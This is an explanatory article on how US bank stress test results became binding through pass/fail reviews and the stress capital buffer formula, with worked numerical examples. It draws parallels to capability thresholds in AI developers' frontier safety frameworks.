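# From pass/fail to the stress capital buffer: how test results become binding obligations for banks and AI developers

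## What makes a test result binding?

A supervisory stress test is a regulator's projection of how much money a bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession and how much of its own funding, or capital, it would have left. The US Federal Reserve, which supervises the country's largest banks, helped run the first such test in 2009, during a financial crisis, and later made stress testing a regular exercise. For most of the following decade, it used the results to approve or reject banks' plans to pay money out to shareholders. Since 2020, a formula has converted each bank's projected loss into a capital requirement. Developers of artificial intelligence now test whether a new model could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. Companies and legislators have to decide what a bad result should oblige a developer to do, and whether the obligation should apply all at once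 or by degrees, two approaches that bank supervisors have already tried.

### Bank capital in one balance sheet

A bank borrows most of the money it lends, largely from depositors. The rest belongs to its shareholders and is called its capital. Depositors and other creditors are owed a specified payment, while holders of capital generally are not, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Bank Regulation* explains. When loans go bad, the losses therefore reduce capital first.

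Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, $93 billion of deposits and other debt, and $7 billion of capital. If $5 billion of its loans become worthless, its capital shrinks to $2 billion, but it still has $95 billion of assets, enough to repay every depositor and other lender. If $8 billion of loans become worthless, it owes more than it owns. A bank that "holds more capital" funds more of its lending with shareholders' money and less with debt, rather than keeping a larger reserve in a vault, as people often imagine.

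How much capital is enough depends on what the bank owns. Regulators give each type of asset a risk weight, a percentage that stands for its riskiness, and count the asset only in that proportion. Til Schuermann, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research centre at the London School of Economics, gives the example of a simple scheme in which commercial loans count as twice as risky as home mortgages. On weights of that kind the imaginary bank looks like this:

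| Asset | Amount ($ billion) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Business loans | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Total | 100 | | 70 |

The capital ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, so a bank with 7 in capital and 70 in risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 10 percent. The most important ratio in US rules counts only common equity tier 1 capital (CET1), which is mainly ordinary shares and retained profits and absorbs losses most dependably. The mandatory minimum is 4.5 percent, and large banks keep well above it. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, Michael Barr (2025) said their ratios had risen since the 2008 crisis from roughly 5 percent to 12 percent or more.

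The ratio is reliable only if the risk weights are accurate. Before 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements*, banks bought highly rated mortgage-backed securities partly because these paid more than other assets with the same risk weight, and the securities then lost far more than anyone expected. Regulators also use a cruder leverage ratio (7 percent for the imaginary bank), which ignores risk, as a backstop in case the weights are wrong. But Schuermann points out that neither ratio showed signs of trouble in 2007. Both describe a bank on the day of measurement, when it can look sound and still be badly exposed to a fall in house prices.

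Banks also choose to reduce their capital by returning it to shareholders through dividends and purchases of their own shares, together called distributions. Suppose the imaginary bank distributes $1 billion and borrows the same amount to keep up its lending. Its capital falls to $6 billion and its ratio to 8.6 percent. Shareholders have good reason to want this, because they receive the cash and each remaining dollar of capital earns a larger share of the profits. But the bank has less capital to protect depositors and the public, which may have to rescue it. Most of the argument about stress tests is about when a supervisor may stop a bank from making such payments.

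### What a stress test computes

The legal scholar Kathryn Judge writes in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that the regulator usually supplies one or more scenarios, the bank supplies data about its loans and investments, and the regulator's own model estimates how the bank would fare. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment reached 10 percent, house prices fell by 30 percent and commercial property prices fell by 39 percent, according to Global Finance's *US Banks Ace Fed's 2026 Stress Test* (2026). The models use those figures to estimate loss rates for each category of loan, then convert the rates into dollar losses for each bank. They also project revenue, because banks still earn interest and fees in a recession and can use that income to absorb losses.

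In the Federal Reserve's version, the projection runs for nine quarters. If supervisors project that the imaginary bank will lose $5.2 billion, all within the first six quarters, and earn $0.4 billion a quarter, its capital falls from $7 billion to $4.2 billion by the end of the sixth quarter. Its capital ratio falls from 10 percent to 6 percent, assuming risk-weighted assets stay at $70 billion. Three more quarters of income raise the ratio to 7.7 percent, but the figure that counts is the low point of 6 percent. A bank that ends the period in good health may have spent a year below the minimum, and its depositors would be unlikely to wait for it to recover.

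The Federal Reserve (2026) projected nearly $708 billion of losses across 32 large banks, with their combined CET1 ratio falling from 12.8 percent to 11.2 percent and then recovering to 12.7 percent. Results varied a good deal between banks. In the Federal Reserve's *Appendix A*, American Express starts at 10.5 percent, falls to 9.7 percent and finishes at 12.8 percent. American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake* reports that no bank came within two percentage points of the 4.5 percent minimum.

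The 2026 stress test results did not bind any bank. Two weeks before publishing them, the Federal Reserve emphasized that they would not affect capital requirements that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed to Release Wall Street Bank Stress Test Results on June 24* (2026). In recent years, similar results would have raised or lowered individual banks' capital requirements. The 2026 test still had a scenario, models and published ratios, so whatever makes a result binding must lie outside the test.

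### The four parts of a binding rule

Any rule based on a test result has four parts, and people who disagree about "the stress test" often disagree about only one of them. The measure here is the lowest projected CET1 ratio. The trigger is the value of the measure at which something happens, such as 4.5 percent. The consequence is what happens then, such as the bank being barred from paying dividends or having to raise capital. The fourth part is any power to waive that consequence. The 2026 test had a measure but no consequence.

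The power to waive is easy to overlook because it may take the form of discretion about whether to act at all. Under the earlier pass/fail system, Barr recalls, the Federal Reserve's Board could object to a bank's capital plan, but did not have to, if the projected numbers were too low or the bank's planning was weak. This left room for judgement about the particular bank. The 2020 formula removed much of that room, and Barr now thinks the exercise lost some of its value as a result, since the Board takes fewer facts about each firm into account. Banks, by contrast, had complained that the earlier assessment was unpredictable and that its qualitative part was subjective.

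Rules that use the same measure can attach consequences to it in different ways. A pass/fail rule has one trigger and one consequence. A tiered rule has several triggers, each with a heavier consequence than the last. A formula calculates a consequence for every value of the result, without any trigger. The Federal Reserve has set the stress capital buffer this way since 2020, calculating each bank's requirement from its projected fall in capital.

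Consider what each form does to the imaginary bank if it wants to distribute $1 billion early in the test period. The rules here are invented and simpler than any real one:

- **Pass/fail.** Supervisors reject the plan if the lowest projected ratio, after the payout, is under 4.5 percent.
- **Tiers.** Supervisors look at the lowest ratio before any payout. At 6 percent or above the bank may distribute $1 billion, between 5 and 6 percent half a billion, and below 5 percent nothing.
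- **Formula.** The bank must start with 4.5 percent plus its own projected fall, and may distribute whatever it has above that.

Now suppose that the supervisors' model had produced losses of $5.3 billion instead of $5.2 billion.

| Rule | Permitted payout if projected losses are $5.2 billion | Permitted payout if they are $5.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | $1 billion (lowest ratio 4.57%) | nothing (lowest ratio 4.43%) |
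| Tiers | $1 billion (lowest ratio 6.0%) | $0.5 billion (lowest ratio 5.9%) |
| Formula | $1.05 billion (requirement 8.5%) | $0.95 billion (requirement 8.6%) |

An extra $0.1 billion of projected loss costs the shareholders $1 billion under pass/fail, $0.5 billion under tiers, and $0.1 billion under the formula. A cliff effect is a large change in consequences caused by a small change in a measured result. It matters more when the measurement is imprecise. The extra loss here is only 2 percent of the total, and it would be surprising if anyone could project losses in a hypothetical recession that precisely. Schuermann expects supervisors' models and banks' own models to disagree routinely, and treats the gap between their results as a range that should contain the most plausible outcome.

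The example favors the formula because it places the bank right at a threshold. Had the projected loss been $3 billion, another $0.1 billion would have changed nothing under pass/fail or tiers, but would still have raised the requirement by $0.1 billion under the formula. A formula replaces rare large jumps with small changes every time supervisors run the test. Banks dislike those changes too, and the Federal Reserve has proposed averaging two years of results to reduce them. A formula also still leaves a threshold, because a bank either meets its calculated requirement or falls short, and the regulator has to decide what happens to a bank that falls short.

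Barr has a different worry, that attaching consequences to a test changes the test. Once results set legal requirements, banks can demand to see the models and scenarios in advance, and he compares full disclosure to handing out exam questions beforehand. He would rather set capital requirements by ordinary regulation, so that the stress test can still be difficult for banks. Barr dissented from the Board's proposals and was outvoted, but his argument suggests that under all three forms of binding rule, firms will try harder to influence a measure when more depends on it.

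### The same parts in AI testing

Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* (2025) follows the International AI Safety Report in defining AI evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's "performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or potential impacts". A capability evaluation is a narrower test of whether a model can do something dangerous. For example, testers might build a copy of a company's computer network and have the model try to break into it fifty times without human help. The developer sets a capability threshold beforehand, which is the level of success it would find alarming, perhaps ten break-ins out of fifty. A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards, which are measures to reduce the risk, such as training it to refuse requests for attacks, monitoring how customers use it, limiting access to vetted customers, and guarding the model against theft. A developer's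 frontier safety framework is its published policy on which thresholds it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches one.

All four parts of a binding rule are present. The measure is the rate of successful break-ins, the trigger is ten in fifty, and the consequence is the set of safeguards or, in a stricter framework, no release until they are in place. The fourth part is the power to waive the rule. If the framework is purely voluntary, the developer holds that power because it wrote the policy and can rewrite it, whereas a bank cannot waive or rewrite the Federal Reserve's rules.

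Unlike a capital ratio, the measure does not show how large the remedy should be, and this affects all three forms of rule. Projected losses and capital are both in dollars, so a formula can require an extra $0.1 billion of capital for an extra $0.1 billion of loss. Nobody has a comparable way to convert break-ins into monitoring. If a model's score rises from ten in fifty to twelve, it is not clear how much more safeguarding it needs, if any. Microsoft also notes that generative AI is harder to evaluate than older machine-learning systems because it accepts almost any input and has a great many uses. AI rules may therefore have to rely on thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises that policymakers should be able to replace the metric as well as change the number. The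 report is discussing thresholds that determine which companies a law covers, but both points also apply here.

### Who has compared the two

The comparison with banks has a few advocates, but many others compete with it. The California report, for example, takes its historical cases from the internet, consumer products and energy. The phrase "AI stress testing" also has an unrelated use in finance, where it can mean testing how banks and insurers would cope with a scenario involving AI. QA Financial's *Standard Chartered legal head flags urgent push for AI stress testing* reports that a lawyer at the bank called for this kind of test out of concern over British MPs' warning that financial firms were unprepared for an "AI-driven market shock".

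The most direct treatment of this question is a case study by Judge, a professor at Columbia Law School. It is one of eight that Microsoft commissioned on testing in fields from aviation to nanoscience. Microsoft's summary of the set, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, contrasts strict testing before release, as for aircraft and medicines, with more adaptive fields such as cybersecurity and bank stress testing, where tests may be used more to understand risk than to trigger enforcement. This somewhat understates how binding American stress tests have been. For years the Federal Reserve could block a bank's distributions because of a test result, and from 2020 the result fed directly into the bank's legal capital requirement. Microsoft's account better fits the Bank of England and the European Central Bank, whose supervisors use the results to inform a judgement,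 and it also fits the American test of 2026.

Judge emphasizes the public money behind the first test. By early 2009 Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalize any bank that turned out to be short of capital and could not raise it from investors. She calls this "critical to the rigor and credibility of the exercise" because regulators hesitate to run a public test that might expose a weak bank and frighten its creditors unless they can contain the damage. Barr, who was at the Treasury at the time, agrees that the backstop played a big role, but he argues that the test had to be rigorous and open because public money was at stake.

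The evidence for either version is a single episode. The government was also guaranteeing banks' funding that year, and the Federal Reserve was intervening heavily, so nobody can say how much the $700 billion contributed to the test's success. Judge's mechanism is still plausible, and it does not depend on anything peculiar to banks. An agency or a company that has no tolerable next step will be slow to announce that a model is dangerous. But the next step in 2009 was unusually simple, because a bank that is $2 billion short of capital recovers when someone gives it $2 billion. Money can pay for more safeguards on an AI model, or compensate a company for a delayed release, but it cannot supply a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build.

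## How did bank stress tests become pass/fail, and why did that end?

In the first US stress test, in 2009, supervisors calculated how much capital each large bank lacked, published the amounts and gave the banks six months to raise the money. They began passing or failing banks only with the annual reviews that started in 2011. By then the emergency had eased, and supervisors were more concerned with how much capital banks could pay out than with how much they should raise.

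### The 2009 test gave each bank a sum to raise

The Federal Reserve and other supervisors launched the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP) in February 2009. It covered the 19 largest US banks, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. Supervisors projected each bank's losses and income to the end of 2010 in a recession worse than forecasters expected. They then calculated how much capital each bank would have to add immediately to finish 2010 with at least 4 percent tier 1 common capital, an earlier version of CET1, and at least 6 percent tier 1 capital. Tier 1 capital is a broader measure that includes preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and take losses after ordinary shares do.

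Projected losses came to about $600 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The projected loss rate on loans, 9.1 percent over two years, was higher than banks had suffered in the worst years of the 1930s. Even so, nine of the 19 banks had enough capital. The other ten had been short by $185 billion at the end of 2008, but share exchanges, asset sales and good income in early 2009 had cut the gap to $74.6 billion by the time the results came out on May 7.

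| Bank | Shortfall at end of 2008 ($ billion) | Still to raise in May 2009 ($ billion) | Still to raise, as share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 46.5 | 33.9 | 2.1% |
| Wells Fargo | 17.3 | 13.7 | 1.3% |
| GMAC | 6.7 | 11.5 | 6.7% |
| Citigroup | 92.6 | 5.5 | 0.6% |
| Regions | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.1% |
| SunTrust | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| KeyCorp | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.7% |
| Morgan Stanley | 8.3 | 1.8 | 0.6% |
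| Fifth Third | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.0% |
| PNC | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.2% |

Citigroup's gap shrank the most, partly because in February it had offered to exchange preferred shares for ordinary ones. Such an exchange brings in no new money, but it counted because nearly all the banks already had enough tier 1 capital in total and too little of the kind that takes losses first.

Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner, Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke and colleagues (2009) set out what a shortfall would mean the day before the results, in *The Treasury Capital Assistance Program and the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*. A bank had until June 8 to agree a plan with its supervisor and until November 9 to carry it out. The plan had to name specific steps, such as selling shares or businesses and holding back dividends, and could not rely on hoped-for increases in revenue. Each bank also had to review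 whether its directors and managers could run it in a crisis, and explain how it would repay earlier government support. The officials insisted that a shortfall did not mean a bank was currently undercapitalized, and that they wanted a one-time cushion against a worse recession.

A bank that could not find investors could apply to the Treasury, which offered to buy preferred shares that would convert into ordinary shares if the bank needed them. The usual limit on these purchases was 2 percent of the bank's risk-weighted assets. On November 9, the Federal Reserve (2009) announced that nine of the ten banks had met their targets by the deadline. Together the ten had issued $39 billion of new shares and similar securities, converted $23 billion of preferred shares into ordinary ones, and gained $9 billion from selling businesses and assets.

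GMAC, a lender to car dealers and car buyers, was the exception. Its $11.5 billion shortfall was about three times as large as any other bank's in proportion to risk-weighted assets, and $9.1 billion of it had to be met with new capital. The Treasury put in $7.5 billion in May, partly to meet that need, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Additional Investment in GMAC LLC* (2009). In December it added $3.8 billion, less than the $5.6 billion supervisors had expected, mainly because the bankruptcy of General Motors had cost GMAC less than they feared, according to F&I Magazine's *GMAC Financial Services Announces Capital and Strategic Actions*. The December payment raised the government's stake from 35 to 56 percent, according to PBS's *U.S. Steers $3.8 Billion in Additional Aid Toward GMAC* (2009), so GMAC stayed open but its other owners lost control.

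SCAP had a 4 percent threshold, but a bank that fell slightly short had to raise only a little capital. PNC had to raise $0.6 billion and Bank of America $33.9 billion, and a bank with $1 billion more in projected losses would have had to raise roughly $1 billion more. The requirement scaled with the test result, as it would again under the 2020 formula.

### Permission to pay shareholders

After the crisis, the Federal Reserve needed a consequence for poor test results that did not depend on the Treasury, and it chose to restrict distributions. The 2011 capital plan rule required each large bank to submit a yearly plan showing how much capital it expected to have and to pay out. The Federal Reserve reviewed the plans together in the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR).

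Some banks had continued to pay dividends and buy back shares well into the early stages of the crisis, which showed why regulators might need to restrain them. The Federal Reserve (2019), in its report on that year's CCAR, describes the review as a counterweight to the temptation to signal strength through payouts when conditions are getting worse. A bank that cuts its dividend while its rivals keep theirs looks weak, so few banks want to cut first.

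A plan could fail on a quantitative objection if the projected capital was too low, or on a qualitative objection if the bank's planning was too weak.

In the quantitative test described in the Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014), supervisors projected each bank's capital through nine quarters of severe recession and subtracted every payout the bank planned to make in normal conditions. The tier 1 common ratio had to stay at 5 percent or above in all nine quarters, and several other ratios had to stay above their legal minimums. The test was stricter than a projection of losses alone because supervisors assumed that a bank would keep buying back its shares through a deep recession. Each decision covered only the next four quarters of payouts, after which the bank had to submit a new plan.

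In 2013 and 2014, supervisors also showed each bank its preliminary results and let it lower, but not raise, its planned payouts before the final decision. This made the quantitative test much less all-or-nothing. The imaginary bank from the earlier example had $7 billion of capital and wanted to distribute $1 billion. Projected losses of $5.3 billion, partly offset by $2.4 billion of income over the same six quarters, would leave it with $4.1 billion before the payout and $3.1 billion after it. That is 4.43 percent of its $70 billion of risk-weighted assets, just under the 4.5 percent minimum, so a strict pass/fail rule would block the entire payout. If the bank can lower its request to $0.95 billion, its lowest ratio becomes exactly 4.5 percent and it passes. Its shareholders then give up $0.05 billion instead of $1 billion.

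Bank of America and Goldman Sachs both used this second chance in 2014. Each would have fallen below at least one minimum under its original plan, and each passed after reducing its planned payouts. The option offered little help to a bank whose projected losses alone would take it below a minimum, and it could not help a bank that failed because of its planning.

In the qualitative review, supervisors examined how a bank identified its own risks, what assumptions it made, how well its controls worked and how its board oversaw the process. The Federal Reserve conducted this second review because one standard scenario cannot capture the particular risks of every bank. A lender with large operations in Mexico or a big custody business might come through an American recession well and still be exposed to a risk the scenario left out. A bank could therefore pass every numerical test by a wide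 margin and still receive an objection.

After either objection, a bank could make no distributions unless the Federal Reserve agreed in writing. In practice, supervisors usually let the bank continue distributions at the previous year's level but refused any increase. When RBS Citizens failed the test in 2014, for example, its parent, RBS (2014), announced that the subsidiary could keep its distributions at the 2013 level.

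### Who failed, and on what ground

The 2014 results show that the two grounds had little to do with each other. The Federal Reserve judged 30 plans and objected to five. The table lists those five, along with three banks that passed with much lower ratios than most of the five.

| Bank | Lowest projected tier 1 common ratio (minimum 5%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| RBS Citizens | 9.0% | Qualitative objection |
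| Santander | 7.9% | Qualitative objection |
| HSBC | 6.6% | Qualitative objection |
| Citigroup | 6.5% | Qualitative objection |
| Goldman Sachs | 5.7%, then 6.1% after cutting payouts | No objection |
| JPMorgan Chase | 5.5% | No objection |
| Bank of America | 5.0%, then 5.3% after cutting payouts | No objection |
| Zions | 4.4% | Quantitative objection |

Capital ratios alone would have identified Zions in 2014, but not the other four banks whose plans the Federal Reserve objected to. From 2015 to 2018, every objection was qualitative and went to a US subsidiary of Santander or Deutsche Bank. In 2019, the Federal Reserve objected to none of the 18 plans, but it approved the plan from Credit Suisse's US business only conditionally and required it to fix weaknesses in its capital planning by October 27.

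### Citigroup in 2014

Citigroup had asked to buy back $6.4 billion of its shares and raise its annual dividend from 4 cents to 20 cents a share, according to Trefis' *Why The Fed Rejected Citigroup’s Capital Plan* (2014). The Federal Reserve rejected the plan because it doubted Citigroup's projections, even though the bank's lowest projected capital ratio was comfortably above the minimum. The bank could not adequately estimate revenue and losses under stress for important parts of its global operations, and its internal scenarios did not reflect the full range of its business. Supervisors had raised some of these problems before and had seen too little improvement.

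They added that no single deficiency would have justified an objection, but together the deficiencies made the planning process unreliable. A bank reading this could tell which practices to fix, but not how many fixes would be enough.

The Fed's rejection froze Citigroup's dividend at 4 cents and stopped its buyback. The shares fell 4.5 percent in after-hours trading, according to *Citigroup Tumbles as Fed Rejects* (2014), a market note that is available as a blog repost and covers only the first reaction. Banking Exchange's *CCAR results surprise analysts* reports that the verdicts surprised some observers. Supervisors normally keep their criticisms of a bank confidential, so investors could not have known how serious the earlier warnings were.

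Borak reported in *Fed Rejects Capital Plans of Citi, Four Others* that rejected banks had up to 90 days to submit a new plan and could ask for longer. Citigroup's shareholders waited about a year, until the Federal Reserve approved the bank's next annual plan in March 2015. The $6.4 billion stayed in the bank and still belonged to them, but they lost the use of it for that year, along with some confidence in the management.

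### The argument over a public verdict

The Federal Reserve introduced the qualitative objection to give banks a strong incentive to fix the poor risk management it had seen during the crisis. Many banks could not properly measure their own risks at the time, according to the Federal Reserve's *Amendments to the Capital Plan Rule* (2019). Supervisors can criticize such failings privately for years, as they had with some of Citigroup's. But when the Federal Reserve publicly objects to a capital plan, shareholders find out that day, and the directors who approved the plan have to answer for the objection.

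One commenter on the 2019 rule argued that the threat of an objection protected the quality of banks' data. Supervisors run their models on information that banks supply. If a bank keeps poor records of its loans, its projected losses will be wrong, and a review of its systems may be the only way to discover the error.

Planning did improve. In the 2018 review, most banks met the Federal Reserve's expectations or came close. It is harder to say how much the pass/fail verdict contributed, because over the same years regulators raised capital minimums and added new buffers, banks hired large planning staffs, and the Federal Reserve itself judged the progress.

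Banks and their trade groups wanted the qualitative verdict removed, and the American Bankers Association had long called for this, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Commenters argued that examiners could assess a bank's planning and address its weaknesses year-round through ordinary supervision, while an unexpected public objection could set off a market reaction that harmed the bank. Citigroup's case partly supports this argument, since its shares fell over failings that supervisors had known about for some time. It also supports keeping the public verdict, because private warnings had not been enough to get the failings fixed.

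Critics of the quantitative objection complained that it duplicated the ordinary capital rule. Since the crisis, that rule had required banks to hold a buffer of 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets above the minimum. A bank that fell into the buffer faced automatic limits on payouts, which tightened as its ratio declined, and in the bottom quarter of the buffer it could pay nothing without approval. Large banks therefore faced two systems for limiting payouts, one that applied all year and one that passed or failed them each March or June. The two also conflicted, because CCAR assumed that banks would make their planned payouts through a severe recession, while the capital rule would have stopped many of them.

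### How the verdict ended

The Federal Reserve withdrew the qualitative objection first, starting with simpler banks. A February 2017 rule exempted banks with $50 billion to $250 billion in assets if they had less than $75 billion in nonbank assets and were not global systemically important banks. Most of the exempted banks already met or nearly met expectations, and the Board concluded that the burden of the review now outweighed its benefits.

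In March 2019 the Federal Reserve extended the exemption from qualitative objections to any bank that had faced the review for four years in a row and passed in the fourth. This immediately exempted 13 of the 18 banks in that year's exercise. The other five were the US businesses of Barclays, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank, TD and UBS, which were newer to CCAR (Federal Reserve, 2019). For them, the rule ended qualitative objections after December 31, 2020, except that a bank that failed in its fourth year would stay subject to them until it passed.

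The Board gave three reasons: banks had more capital, they planned better, and examiners could now assess their planning through a new rating system for large institutions. A bank with weak practices could still receive a deficient rating and possibly an enforcement action. The vote was 4 to 1, with Governor Lael Brainard opposed, according to regreport.info's *For 13 big financial firms, Fed won’t use ‘qualitative objection’* (2019).

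In *Fed Deregulation Of Bank Capital Distributions Increases Risks To The Public* (2019), Marcus Stanley, policy director of the advocacy coalition Americans for Financial Reform, argued that the change would let banks pay capital out to shareholders even when supervisors had found dangerous shortcomings in their risk management and data systems. The Federal Reserve could still act against such a bank, but the payout would no longer stop automatically in the meantime. His objection is strongest for a bank like Citigroup in 2014, which had ample projected capital but had been slow to respond to private criticism.

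A year later, the Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020), published on March 18 and effective on May 18, replaced the quantitative objection with the stress capital buffer. The first buffers took effect on October 1, 2020. For the three months before that, banks needed the Federal Reserve's permission to distribute more than the quarterly average it had last approved.

The Board said it made the change because the capital plan rule and the capital rule had similar goals but had developed separately. Once the stress test result was part of the capital requirement, automatic payout limits would replace the annual objection. A few banks could still receive a qualitative objection in 2020, but the Board would not treat low projected ratios as a planning failure that justified one.

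Commenters generally supported removing the quantitative objection, but they disagreed about the changes that came with it. Some wanted the Federal Reserve to keep assuming nine quarters of dividends and share purchases, because banks had made such payments as the 2008 crisis began. The new rule counted only four quarters of dividends and no share purchases. Critics also wanted banks to keep asking permission before paying out more than they had planned. The Board's original proposal kept that requirement, but the final rule dropped it, so a bank that met its capital requirements only had to report the extra payment within 15 days.

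After the two objections ended, each bank's projected loss directly and publicly helped set its capital requirement. The supervisors' opinion of a bank's planning went into a rating that they share with the bank but not with its investors.

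## How does the stress capital buffer turn a projected loss into a requirement?

In 2020, the stress capital buffer (SCB) replaced the fixed 2.5 percent buffer for banks with $100 billion or more in assets. The Federal Reserve calculates the SCB from each bank's own stress test. The calculation is simple, and banks and their critics argued mostly about what should go into it and about what should happen to a bank that falls slightly short.

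### The calculation

The Federal Reserve set out the formula in its 2020 rule:

SCB = (starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio) + (four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)

To calculate a bank's stress capital buffer (SCB), supervisors take its actual capital ratio on December 31 and subtract the lowest ratio they project for any of the next nine quarters. They then add the dividends the bank plans to pay on its ordinary shares in the fourth to seventh quarters of the projection, divided by the risk-weighted assets they project for the quarter in which the ratio is lowest. They calculate the SCB to one decimal place, and if the result is below 2.5 percent, the bank's SCB is 2.5 percent.

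A bank that holds the minimum capital ratio plus its own projected fall could go through the scenario's recession and still meet the minimum in its worst quarter. The dividend term adds enough to cover a year of dividends as well.

A hypothetical bank has $800 billion of risk-weighted assets and a CET1 ratio of 12.0 percent. It earns $10 billion a year and pays all of it out, $4 billion in dividends and $6 billion in buybacks. Supervisors project that its ratio would fall to 8.6 percent under stress. The bank is also one of the eight US banks subject to a surcharge for systemic importance, an extra capital requirement meant to make a very large bank bear some of the cost its failure would impose on everyone else. Its surcharge is 2.0 percent.

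| Part of the requirement | Percent of risk-weighted assets | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 4.5 | 36.0 |
| Projected fall (12.0 − 8.6) | 3.4 | 27.2 |
| Four quarters of dividends (4 ÷ 800) | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Surcharge for systemic importance | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| Total | 10.4 | 83.2 |

The bank's SCB is 3.9 percent, the sum of the two middle lines of the table (3.4 and 0.5). The bank holds $96 billion in capital, $12.8 billion more than the required $83.2 billion. The rules also allow a countercyclical buffer of up to 2.5 percent, which the Federal Reserve can impose when lending grows too fast. That buffer is zero in this example.

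Holding more capital does not lower a bank's SCB. If this bank had started at 13.0 percent with the same loans and income, its projected low would have been about 9.6 percent and the fall would still have been 3.4 points. Extra capital made it easier to pass the old pass/fail review, but under the formula it gives the bank more room above an unchanged requirement. To reduce the requirement, the bank has to take less risk, earn more in the projection or plan smaller dividends.

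One commenter wanted the Federal Reserve to fix the buffer in dollars, because losses in the test do not always change in proportion to risk-weighted assets. The Board kept the percentage so that the requirement would grow with the bank between tests. If the example bank expands to $850 billion of risk-weighted assets by the spring, an SCB of 3.9 percent requires $33.2 billion of capital instead of $31.2 billion. A fixed dollar amount would have required no additional buffer capital to cover recession losses on the new $50 billion of assets.

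Supervisors also assume that the bank's assets stay the same size throughout the projection. Until 2020 they assumed growth, which lowered projected capital ratios. At its low point the example bank has $68.8 billion of capital, which is 8.6 percent of $800 billion. If its assets had grown 5 percent to $840 billion, the ratio would have been 8.2 percent and the SCB about 0.4 percentage points higher. Opponents of the change said that banks' balance sheets have grown in past periods of stress, and that the test should check whether banks could keep lending. The Board replied that constant assets made the test simpler and still discouraged banks from planning to cut credit in a recession.

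These choices favored banks without a surcharge. Under the old review, the example bank would have needed about 9.8 percent to pass, even without the growth assumption. That is the sum of the minimum, the 3.4-point fall, and 1.9 points for six quarters of dividends and buybacks, if the low came in the sixth quarter. The old pass mark left out the surcharge. The formula leaves out most of the payouts but includes the surcharge, so the bank now needs 10.4 percent. An otherwise identical bank without a surcharge needs only 8.4 percent.

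The Board's own estimates, based on test results from 2013 to 2019, show the same split. CET1 requirements would have been $46 billion (7 percent) higher on average for the systemically important banks and $35 billion (10 percent) lower for the others. The average net increase was $11 billion, or 1 percent, but the net change in individual years ranged from a decrease of $59 billion to an increase of $78 billion.

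### Why dividends count and buybacks do not

The fourth to seventh quarters of the projection are the twelve months in which an SCB applies. The projection starts in January, so its fourth quarter begins in October and its seventh ends the following September. The bank therefore has to fund in advance the dividends it plans to pay while the buffer is in force.

Adding $0.8 billion to the example bank's dividend plan would raise its SCB from 3.9 to 4.0 percent and its required capital by $0.8 billion, while adding the same amount to its planned buybacks would leave the SCB unchanged.

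The Board gave two reasons for counting dividends. Banks had kept paying them during the 2008 crisis, and dividends tend to be high when the economy is strong. Counting them raises the requirement in good years, which partly offsets the tendency of capital rules to relax in a boom and tighten in a slump.

The Board was less explicit about why it left out buybacks. A bank can stop buying its own shares without alarming many people, and some commenters noted that banks usually cut buybacks before dividends. The Board expected the automatic payout limits to restrain any payouts the SCB did not count. That is reasonable if banks stop buybacks early in a crisis. If a bank does not, it enters its buffer sooner and relies more on the limits to preserve its capital.

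Supervisors treat payments on preferred shares and similar instruments even more strictly. Investors see a missed payment as a sign of serious weakness, so banks try to make these payments even under stress. Supervisors therefore deduct them in every quarter of the projection, and the 3.4-point fall already includes them.

Several commenters called the dividend term complicated and punitive, given that the payout limits already existed. They asked the Board to at least let a bank pay its planned dividends if its ratio had fallen only into the dividend part of its buffer. The Board admitted that the term made the calculation more complex, but kept it without that exception.

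### What happens below the line

A bank at or below its requirement may keep operating, but it faces a payout limit, which caps its distributions and discretionary bonuses for the next quarter. It has not broken the law in the way that a bank below the 4.5 percent minimum has. *Capital conservation buffer, countercyclical capital buffer amount, and GSIB surcharge*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets out the current schedule. It divides the bank's required buffer into four equal bands and allows the bank to pay out a smaller share of its "eligible retained income" in each lower band. The example bank's eligible retained income is its average quarterly profit, $2.5 billion.

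The bank's required buffer above the 4.5 percent minimum is 5.9 percentage points, the sum of its 3.9 percent SCB and 2.0 percent surcharge. Each quarter of the buffer is therefore 1.475 points, or $11.8 billion.

| CET1 ratio | Share of income it may pay out | Limit for the quarter | What the bank can still pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10.4% | No limit | None | Everything it planned |
| Above 8.925%, up to 10.4% | 60% | $1.5 billion | The $1 billion dividend, plus $0.5 billion for buybacks and bonuses |
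| Above 7.45%, up to 8.925% | 40% | $1.0 billion | The dividend only |
| Above 5.975%, up to 7.45% | 20% | $0.5 billion | Half the dividend |
| 5.975% or below | 0% | Nothing | Nothing |

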